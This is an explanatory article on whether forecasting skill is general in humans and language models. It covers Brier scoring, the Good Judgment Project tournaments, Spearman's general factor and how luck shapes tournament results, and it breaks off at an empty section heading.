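# Is There a General Forecasting Ability in Humans and Language Models?

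## What it means for forecasting ability to be general

Forecasting means stating how likely future events are. Researchers usually ask for a probability, such as a 70% chance that a president leaves office by December. Some people forecast more accurately than others, and some of them stay ahead for years. Psychologists disagree about whether these people share one ability that applies to any subject, a set of separate skills, or just the intelligence and hard work that help with most mental tasks. The same question arises for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can state probabilities when asked. The question matters most when nobody can check a forecast, because the forecaster's record on other questions may then be the main reason to believe it.

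### Forecasting questions and the Brier score

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a fixed date and a stated rule for deciding the answer. Without these, a forecaster can always claim to have been right. The phrase "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90% (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Even a dated question can be too vague to score. For a question on whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, the organisers had to define "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015). Once the outcome is known, the question is *resolved* and anyone can score the forecasts on it.

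The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to say anything other than what they thought. To compute it for a yes-or-no question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result. For a forecast of 70%:

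- if the event happens, the score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

The Brier score of a record is the average of its scores on individual questions. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles each score on a yes-or-no question. The 70% forecast then scores 0.18 or 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of the tournament research uses this doubled scale, but the two scales are easy to mix up. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the doubled formula for a correct 60% forecast but reports the result as 0.16, the score on the single scale.

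The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states the probability *q*. The score that this forecaster should expect, on the single scale, is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and so would do better to exaggerate.

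The forecaster can't change the other term, *p*(1 − *p*). If the belief is right, this term is 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. A person who answers only easy questions will therefore get low scores without any special skill.

A good Brier score is also different from good *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the doubled scale. The forecasts in the illustration, which were generally higher when it rained, scored better, at 0.19. To score well, a forecaster has to know how often it rains and also tell wet days from dry ones.

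### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on individual forecasters comes from a series of forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams competed. Each recruited its own forecasters and developed its own method for combining their answers, while the intelligence community chose the questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers from the University of Pennsylvania, won. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. By the end of the tournaments, the project had collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, according to the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues.

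The questions covered topics like oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. They came in four formats, and 150 of the 199 questions in the first two years had yes-or-no answers.

| Format | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Will Bashar al-Assad remain president of Syria through January 2012? | Yes or no |
| Multinomial | Who will win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012? | Two named candidates, or neither |
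| Ordered | When will Nouri al-Maliki cease to be prime minister of Iraq? | Three successive periods, or none of them |
| Conditional | Will North Korea carry out another nuclear test, if the UN adds names to a sanctions list and if it does not? | Yes or no under each condition |

Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their answers until a question closed. On this mixture of formats, assigning equal probabilities to all the options would have scored 0.53 on the doubled scale. The average participant in the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues scored 0.30.

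The volunteers were an unusual group. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who got in, 83% were men and 76% were US citizens. The project then randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, join a team, or trade in a prediction market. It also gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability or in imagining scenarios.

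At the end of the first year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters*. It chose 60, five from each experimental condition, so trained team members could not fill all the places. The superforecasters spent the second year in five elite teams of 12, and the project made a new selection every year. Some experts whom the project informally consulted expected the lucky winners to fall back towards the average, while others thought past performance and high IQ would help them keep doing well. According to the research group AI Impacts, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next.

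Superforecasters received a flattering title and excellent teammates at the same time, so their later scores reflect this treatment as well as their ability. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label.

### Accuracy, performance and ability

*Accuracy* is a property of a single forecast. A 90% forecast for an event that doesn't happen is inaccurate, though it may have been sensible given the evidence at the time. *Performance* is the accuracy of a whole record of forecasts. *Ability* is a trait that researchers infer from performance, namely the level of accuracy a person would tend to reach if luck and circumstances evened out.

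Performance also depends on factors other than ability, such as timing and the choice of questions. Most questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a person who habitually waits will look better than an equally able person who answers at once. In the first year of the tournament, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on the doubled scale for forecasts from a question's first week and 0.31 for forecasts from its last week, according to the 2014 article by Mellers and colleagues. People can also score better by choosing easier questions. To correct for this, the project's researchers *standardised* scores within each question by subtracting the question's average score from each person's score and dividing by the spread. This removes most of the advantage of picking easy questions but does little to correct for timing.

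The simplest statistical model writes an observed score as a true level plus an error:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

Here *X* is the recorded performance, *T* is ability, and *E* is error, the part of the performance that would change if the person repeated the year with different questions and different luck. The model works well only if the errors are random. If some forecasters always answer late, the advantage this gives them is counted in *T*, and the researcher mistakes it for ability.

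### Four claims about forecasting skill

People who say that forecasting is a skill, or a general skill, may be making any of four claims. Most tests of them use *correlations*. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1: it is near 1 when people who score high on one measure also score high on another, and near 0 when one measure is no help in guessing the other. (Since low Brier scores are good, a negative correlation between Brier scores and an intelligence test means that the more intelligent people forecast better.)

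The most modest claim is that the scores are *reliable*, meaning that differences between forecasters' scores mostly reflect something real about the forecasters rather than chance. In the model above, reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. A researcher can estimate it by randomly splitting a year's questions into two halves and correlating people's scores on them. With only ten questions, the correlation will be low even if people differ greatly in ability, because there are too few questions for luck to average out.

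Reliable scores from one year may not show how well a forecaster will do in the next. Suppose that most questions in a given year concern dramatic changes that don't happen. A forecaster who says 5% to everything will do well on both halves of the year's questions, and this will show up in the split-half test as a real difference, which in a sense it is. But if the following year brings a run of coups and defaults, the same habit will produce very poor scores. *Stability*, the degree to which forecasters keep their relative standing from one period to the next, must therefore be established separately, using records from more than one period.

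Neither property shows whether skill *carries across subjects*. An expert on the Middle East may beat everyone on Syria for a decade and be no use on oil prices. Ranking near the top of a tournament with hundreds of mixed questions doesn't settle the matter either. If each volunteer is strong in a few subjects, and the organisers keep the mixture of subjects much the same every year, then people whose specialities come up often will stay near the top without being good at forecasting in general. Testing for general ability requires scoring each subject separately and checking whether those who do well in one also do well in the others.

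The final claim is that forecasting skill is *distinct from intelligence*. Skill might carry across every subject because intelligence helps with all of them. To test this, a researcher has to measure intelligence independently and check whether, among people with equal test scores, those who forecast well in one subject still tend to forecast well in another. But short intelligence tests are noisy, so people with equal scores will still differ somewhat in intelligence, and those differences will look like a separate talent for forecasting.

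### Spearman's school marks

The standard tools for testing whether skill carries across subjects are more than a century old. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman analysed the marks of boys at a preparatory school in Classics, French, English and mathematics, along with their rank in music and their results on a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All 15 correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and the pitch test to 0.83 between Classics and French. Music rank correlated more strongly with Classics marks (0.63) than with the pitch test.

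When scores on every pair of tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. Spearman also noticed that Classics had the highest correlations with nearly everything else, followed by French, English and mathematics, and that this order stayed almost the same whichever measure he compared them with. He explained this by supposing that each subject depended to a different degree on something common to them all, and otherwise on something specific to that subject.

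In modern terms the common part is a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. If two tests share only this factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Spearman also saw that chance errors lower correlations, so two noisy tests of exactly the same thing will correlate poorly. He therefore divided the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. To check the method, he used the results of a man and a woman who each shot repeatedly at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The man's results correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. The man's own rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. With these as the reliabilities, the corrected correlation is 0.52 divided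 by √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as expected when both people aim at the same bands.

A low correlation between forecasting scores in different subjects therefore proves little by itself. If scores on elections and scores on economics each had a reliability of 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 between them would be consistent with a single ability behind both. But the correction is fragile. When Spearman applied it to his pupils, some correlations came out at 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. He attributed the excess to chance and used a second formula to average it out. His samples were very small (the preparatory school had 33 boys, and his main results used only the 22 who took music lessons), and any error in the estimated reliabilities carries over to the corrected correlation.

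### A worked example

Suppose a few hundred people make forecasts about elections, armed conflict and economics. The invented figures below show how their average scores in the three subjects correlate.

| | Elections | Conflict | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Conflict | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Economics | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |
| **Loading on the general factor** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

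All the correlations are positive, so there is a positive manifold. Each correlation equals the product of the two subjects' loadings in the bottom row: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for elections and conflict, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for elections and economics, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for conflict and economics. The square of a subject's loading is therefore the product of the two correlations that involve the subject, divided by the one that does not. For elections this is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

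The square of a subject's loading is the share of the variance in that subject's scores that the general factor accounts for. It is 64% for elections, 49% for conflict and 36% for economics, or about 50% on average. Someone one standard deviation above the mean on the factor would score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on elections and 0.6 above the mean on economics.

The other half of the variance is a mixture of luck and skill specific to one subject, which can be separated with a reliability estimate but not from the table alone. If the economics scores had a reliability of 0.8, 20% of their variance would be chance, the general factor would account for 36%, and the other 44% would be skill specific to economics. An economics specialist would then still be worth consulting, even though a general factor existed.

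Three subjects are too few to test whether a single factor explains the correlations, because with three loadings to choose, one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations perfectly. Four subjects make a test possible. They can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if one factor accounts for all the correlations, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same product each time. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close given how few boys were in the sample, though not equal.

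### What a general factor leaves open

A general factor describes differences among the people in a sample. If all the forecasters in a tournament followed the news equally closely, following the news would contribute nothing to the factor, even though they all needed to do it. Volunteers who have degrees and are willing to take two hours of tests probably differ less in intelligence than the public does, so a factor that emerges among them may look different in a broader group. The factor also depends on the topics of the questions. A factor that spans topics as varied as elections, wars and oil prices might still not extend to clinical trials or football.

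The factor summarises correlations but does not identify their cause. Spearman attributed his results to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later work. He observed that two men's fortunes may rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock, while the weather may vary with sunspots through a far more complicated chain of causes. The correlation alone does not distinguish the two cases. The invented table of forecasting scores could come from one aptitude, from several overlapping skills, or from some volunteers working ten hours a week and others one. More factor analysis of the same table would not show which explanation is right, so a researcher would have to record the volunteers' hours or change them.

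## Four views of what good forecasters have in common

People who study, sell or practice forecasting attribute lasting success to four things: a general forecasting skill, ordinary intelligence and hard work, familiarity with one kind of question, or the teams and methods around the forecaster. Few people hold only one of these views. The Good Judgment Project's researchers, for example, credited their superforecasters' results to thinking ability, task-specific skills, motivation and stimulating company. But the views lead to different expectations about language models and about how a good forecaster will do after changing subject or losing their team.

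### A general skill

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) write in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that research so far indicates that forecasting skill is "a unique and stable trait". Mellers and colleagues profiled the best forecasters in their tournament, who were open-minded, knew a lot about geopolitics, and were good at inductive reasoning and detecting patterns. People who deliberated longer and revised their forecasts more often also tended to be more accurate.

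This view holds that forecasting skill is general, whether or not it is inborn, and that it involves more than intelligence. In *The Ability to Predict the Future Is Just Another Skill*, an interview with Inverse, Tetlock attributed the amateurs' success against intelligence analysts to their "intrinsic motivation". In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found that sensitivity to base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) helped predict accuracy even after they allowed for general intelligence.

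If this view is right, people's scores in any two subjects should correlate, and much of the correlation should survive after researchers allow for intelligence and effort. In the invented table above, scores on elections and economics correlated at 0.48. Suppose that a combined measure of intelligence and effort correlates at 0.4 with the elections scores and at 0.3 with the economics scores. The *partial correlation*, which is what remains after removing the influence of that measure, is

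(0.48 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.41.

Most of what the two subjects share would then come from something else. A person with the skill should also stay ahead when working alone or on an unfamiliar topic. Language models with equal scores on general benchmarks should still differ in forecasting, and the same models should do best on elections, wars and prices.

Supporters of this view have mostly studied geopolitical forecasting. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results would hold in other fields, particularly those where forecasters have more expertise.

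### Intelligence, homework and a feel for probability

Linch Zhang spent much of six months in 2020 forecasting or thinking about forecasting. Zhang concluded that, to a first approximation, good forecasters are fairly smart, are willing to do the homework and have an intuitive sense of probability. Zhang also thought that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, gave forecasters too much credit. They would ask a forecaster for a probability, get an offhand "10%" and treat it as a fully informed estimate. Zhang thought a reasonable person who has spent ten times as long on a question as a forecaster should almost always trust their own answer over the forecaster's.

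The blogger Scott Alexander objected to treating superforecasters as a different kind of person in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016): "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." The project had not found any gap between them and the rest. This is a good argument against a separate class of people, but it doesn't rule out a general skill, which could vary smoothly, as height does. Some sceptics go further and think that superforecasters are not even rare among able people. One guessed, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety would earn the title if they put in the time.

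On this view too, scores in different subjects should correlate, but the partial correlation, controlling for intelligence and effort, should be much lower. If intelligence and effort together correlated at 0.8 with scores on elections and at 0.6 with scores on economics, they would fully account for a correlation of 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) between the two sets of scores, and the partial correlation would be zero. Intelligent newcomers who work hard should also score nearly as well as the superforecasters.

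For language models, forecasting scores should rise with general capability, and much of the remaining difference should come from how much research each system does. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, call forecasting "a robust measure of general intelligence" in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with a rival company, Preseen, has moved towards a similar position. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that AI needs to do this less. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican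 newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

The weak point of this view is the feel for probability. If people differ in it, it helps in every subject, and intelligence tests don't measure it, then it is a general forecasting skill with a more modest name. The finding about base rates would fit either description.

### Skill at one kind of question

Some critics accept the tournament results but doubt that they generalize very far. Many of them work on AI safety and think that people trust superforecasters too much about AI. They argue that a good record justifies trust only in its own subject, and that superforecasters built theirs mainly on geopolitical questions that closed within months. Almost any intellectual work can be described as forecasting. A chess player predicts which move will win, but nobody would consult a superforecaster instead of a grandmaster. An official at a charitable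 foundation predicts what each applicant would achieve with a grant, and probably does it better than a superforecaster would. On this view, the most important feature of a question is how much specialist knowledge it requires.

Alexander holds a moderate version of this view in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), arguing that it would be foolish to doubt superforecasters on the kinds of events that tournaments have tested, such as next year's elections and wars. Alexander is less sure about questions that are long-term, society-wide or very strange, partly because AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have.

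Unless people say in advance which questions are outside forecasters' range, this position lets them dismiss any forecast they dislike. The same essay contains an example. When Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, the answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at, while admitting that this was "a bad look".

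Defenders of superforecasters also reply that many important questions have no proper experts. How quickly AI will change the economy, for example, depends on regulation, technical progress and how fast businesses adopt it, and nobody has a tested record in all three.

If forecasting skill is specific to one kind of question, forecasters' accuracy should correlate strongly between related subjects, such as elections and coups, and weakly between less related ones, such as elections and clinical trials. A tournament confined to geopolitics can't test this because it has no questions on the less related subjects.

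Language models should do well on familiar kinds of questions with plenty of data and worse elsewhere. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment's commentary on a survey of experts and superforecasters, reports that many respondents expected roughly this pattern. They thought AI excelled at weather, sports and finance but struggled with geopolitics when data were sparse. The form of a question may matter too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers told Alexander that they expected this weakness to fade gradually.

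### A process more than a person

Warren Hatch runs Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he defines superforecasting as "a specific, research-backed, team-based process", not just skill at forecasting. He attributes its accuracy to combining the forecasts of a diverse group of trained people. Hatch has a commercial interest in this definition, since his company owns the trademarks *Superforecaster* and *Superforecasting* and is building its own AI tools.

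According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, even a client's basic order gets at least 16 superforecasters per question. The company combines their answers by a set method, has "red teams" challenge them, and updates the forecast as news arrives. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters, uses forecasts from about eight people per question, who worked without teams and under tight time limits. Good Judgment argues that a study of the best humans can do would have looked quite different from ForecastBench.

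There is a simple mathematical reason why combining forecasts helps. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, and it scores 0.09. In general, if *q̄* is the average of the individual forecasts *q* and *o* is the outcome,

(*q̄* − *o*)² = average of (*q* − *o*)² − average of (*q* − *q̄*)².

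The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it can't be negative. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than its contributors do on average, and its advantage is largest when they disagree most. This advantage doesn't require any of them to become a better forecaster. But the person who said 90% still beat the group, so finding such people is useful if they can repeat the performance. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) points out that most research on crowds has focused on collecting and combining estimates and has taken individual skill as given.

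Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gained from working together. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives figures from Tetlock in which ordinary teams had Brier scores about 10% lower than the crowd's, prediction markets did about 20% better than ordinary teams, and teams of superforecasters did 15% to 30% better than the markets. The last comparison doesn't isolate the value of teamwork, because the superforecaster teams also had better members. The company Good Judgment selects people by their individual records. Hatch says that people must answer at least 100 questions on its public website before they can become certified superforecasters.

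If process accounts for most of superforecasters' advantage, they should lose much of it when they work alone, and ordinary people should gain much of it when they join a good team. Some of the correlation between accuracy on different topics would also be an artefact of working conditions. If half the volunteers in a tournament had training and teammates and the other half had neither, the first half would do better on both elections and economics, so a general factor would appear even if the volunteers didn't differ in ability. The factor should shrink when researchers compare only people who worked under the same conditions.

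For language models, the equivalent of a team is the *harness*, the program around a model that runs searches, samples the model repeatedly and combines forecasts. On this view, a good harness should matter more than the model inside it, and a large group of mediocre systems should do well together. One recent result goes against the second expectation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten Pros, professional forecasters chosen by the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of the top ten bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, a gap well within the range of chance, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

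Hatch expects AI to forecast very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but considers geopolitics and emerging technology hard cases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters. Hatch objects that the two groups have never answered the same questions at the same time with the same information.

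### Forecasting and judgment

People who consult a good forecaster often want good judgment, which is broader than skill at forecasting. Linch (2020), in *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, asked other effective altruists how the two differ. One respondent estimated that forecasting is perhaps 1% of good judgment and listed dozens of other parts, including setting an agenda, creative thinking and knowing whom to trust. Linch answered that good forecasters already do many of these things. They have to know which experts to believe, recognise when an analogy holds, and look for evidence against a favoured conclusion.

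Another reply cited the book *Prediction Machines*, in which Agrawal and colleagues treat prediction and judgment as separate parts of a decision. By judgment they mean weighing trade-offs. Suppose two officials agree that a town has a 20% chance of flooding and that evacuating it would cost £1 million. One thinks a flood would do £10 million of harm if people stayed, so the expected harm is £2 million and this official should order the evacuation. The other puts the harm at £4 million, so the expected harm is £0.8 million and this official should not order it. Both will get the same Brier score whether or not the town floods, because their forecasts are identical.

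Some errors that matter a great deal for decisions hardly affect the Brier score. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% should expect a score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. But if the disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as it costs to prevent, prevention is worth ten times its cost, and someone who believed the 0% forecast would see no reason to pay for it.

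Good judgment also includes choosing which questions to answer. Linch eventually divided good judgment into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions with them. Forecasting directly concerns only the models, and even the world's best Brier score doesn't help anyone much if the question is useless. *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, takes a narrower view. It treats judgment as weighing complex information and reaching calibrated conclusions, which is close to forecasting, but it too counts picking the right questions as an additional element.

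Tournaments record little of this. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) observe in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that scoring rules use only the forecasts people submit, not which questions they chose. Language models may also be worse at writing questions than at answering them. When Good Judgment had AI systems draft forecasting questions, the drafts had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer or relied on data that didn't exist.

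Apart from values, judgment is arguably a form of forecasting, though nobody can score most of the predictions it involves. If an action is good because of its consequences, choosing well means predicting what each option would lead to, and choosing a question means predicting which answer will be useful. But once the town has evacuated, no one can observe what would have happened if people had stayed. Some questions that call for judgment also aren't about future events. Michael St. Jules, another participant in the 2020 discussion, gave consciousness and ethics as examples. One could forecast what experts will eventually say about them, but the experts could be wrong.

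### Where the views part

| View | Luck in individual records | A new subject | After allowing for intelligence and effort | Uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Small over many questions | Skill carries over | Clear differences remain | A good record is some reason for trust |
| Intelligence and homework | Small over many questions | Skill carries over if the person does the work | Little remains | Trust able people who have studied the question |
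| One kind of question | Small within a subject | Skill weakens with distance | Subject knowledge remains | A good record counts for little |
| Process | Possibly large | Skill carries over if the team and methods do | Differences shrink under equal conditions | Trust depends on whether the methods work without feedback |

Some of these views would fail if individual forecasting records were mostly luck, since there would be no lasting differences between people for talent, diligence or subject knowledge to explain. The process view could still be right, because the average of many forecasts can be accurate even if nobody can tell which contributors are best.

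No result can directly settle the disagreement about uncheckable questions. Researchers can only measure how far skill extends among questions with known outcomes, then judge how much to trust it beyond them. A general factor spanning elections, epidemics and clinical trials would justify more trust than one spanning elections and coups, because it would show that skill carries over between very different subjects. But in all of these subjects forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and some of their skill may depend on that feedback.

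## How much of a forecasting record is skill and how much is luck

Winning a single forecasting tournament is weak evidence of skill. A typical tournament has about 100 questions and hundreds of entrants, so some people will do very well by luck.

### Who wins a prediction tournament

The statistician David Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, analysed tournaments scored like golf, in which everyone faces the same questions and the lowest total wins. A contestant's total is the sum of their Brier scores on the single scale. If event *i* has a true probability *pᵢ* and the contestant states *qᵢ*, the expected total is the expected score for one question, added up over all of them:

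Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)².

Only the second sum depends on the contestant. Aldous measures inaccuracy by σ, the square root of the average of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)². A contestant with a σ of 0.1 is typically off by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 per question to the expected total.

Aldous then simulated tournaments of 100 questions, with ten events at each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A contestant with a σ of 0.10 states a probability that is ten percentage points too high or too low, at random, on every question. When only two contestants compete, one with a σ of 0.10 beats one with a σ of 0.15 in 78% of tournaments, and one with a σ of 0.20 in 92%.

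Among 300 contestants whose forecast error (σ) was spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

In a tournament of 100 coin tosses, scored by total squared error so that lower is better, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random averages 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. In a large field, a few of these people will score about 23 by luck, three standard deviations better than their average. The best forecasters can't get that lucky, because they all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score.

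This result requires some contestants to be almost perfect. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, with σ between 0.15 and 0.45, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though less accurate contestants still won often. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them will make an error that happens to improve their score. Aldous considers the independence assumption the model's more serious departure from reality.

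Contestants can also deliberately rely on luck to win. Honest forecasts give the best (lowest) expected Brier score, but a prize for first place rewards an unusually low score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes 10,000 simulated tournaments of ten questions each. Contestants who strategically exaggerated their forecasts towards 0% or 100% did best. Honest, highly skilled forecasters did worst of the four types, behind even the lucky members of an unskilled group.

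The Good Judgment Project chose the top 2% of its forecasters rather than a single winner, which makes its selection less sensitive to one person's luck. But Aldous found a similar pattern among the top ten finishers in the simulations, so choosing a small group doesn't remove the influence of luck.

### Fifty questions and five hundred

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a limit on the role of luck in comparing two forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation due to chance in the gap between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√*N* over *N* questions.

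Suppose Ana's σ is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.15. Ana's true advantage is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125 per question. If their errors are unrelated, their forecasts typically differ by √(0.10² + 0.15²), or about 0.18.

| Number of questions | Ana's expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead, at most | Chance that Ana is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | About 69% |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 0.008 | About 94% |

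After 50 questions, Ben is ahead almost one time in three. Asking ten times as many questions reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). Ana and Ben would need to answer about 830 questions for Ana's expected lead to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The Good Judgment Project asked fewer questions than that in four years.

These figures change if the errors or the questions are related. If Ana and Ben tend to make the same mistakes, their forecasts differ less and it takes fewer questions to tell who is better. But if ten questions all depend on whether one ceasefire holds, they provide little more evidence than one question.

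*Who has the best probabilities?* also gives a rule of thumb. If two people's forecasts on 100 questions typically differ by 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores is unlikely to be luck. This works for two people chosen in advance, but not for comparing a tournament's winner with the average entrant, since the winner is chosen for having a low score. If the forecasts of 300 equally skilled people also typically differed by 0.1, luck alone would put the winner about 0.02 ahead of the average.

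### Reliability and the length of a record

Since an observed score *X* is ability *T* plus random error *E*, its reliability depends on how much each of the two varies:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the same people produce two records of equal length with unrelated errors, the records share only *T*, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability by splitting a record in half.

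A tournament's scores can be reliable even if the top scorer isn't the best forecaster. In Aldous's tournament with 300 contestants, differences in accuracy give the totals a variance of about 7.2, while luck adds about 2.0 on average (ignoring that forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%). The reliability is therefore about 7.2/9.2, or 0.78, which many psychologists would accept in a test. Such scores are good at separating the most accurate third of the field from the least accurate third, but poor at separating the best contestant from the 50th best, because those two hardly differ in accuracy.

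Longer records are more reliable because luck averages out. If a record becomes *k* times as long, the error variance of its average score falls to Var(*E*)/*k*, while Var(*T*) stays the same. This gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, in which *r* is the reliability of the original record:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked without teams and had each forecast at least twice on an average of 43 questions. When they randomly split each person's questions into halves of about 21, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other. The full record is twice as long as each half, so *k* is 2 and the reliability is 2 × 0.74 / (1 + 0.74) = 0.85. The same formula gives about 0.57 for ten questions and 0.93 for 100.

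The formula assumes that the extra questions are like the old ones, which need not hold from one year to the next.

### How unreliable scores hide a correlation

The correction that Spearman tried out on the target shooters comes from this relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If accuracy and numeracy truly correlate at 0.6, but reliability is 0.5 for the accuracy scores and 0.7 for the numeracy test, a researcher will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. Psychologists call this weakening *attenuation*.

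In one sample in the 2021 article by Himmelstein and colleagues, scores on a number-series completion test correlated at 0.30 with forecasting accuracy. The test's reliability was 0.77. Accuracy in the first half of the season correlated at 0.60 with accuracy in the second half, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of 0.75 for the whole season. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the correlation to 0.30/√(0.77 × 0.75), or about 0.39.

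The correction doesn't help when a test is too unreliable. In the same sample, a 15-question quiz on political knowledge had an estimated reliability of zero, so correcting its correlation with accuracy would mean dividing by zero.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

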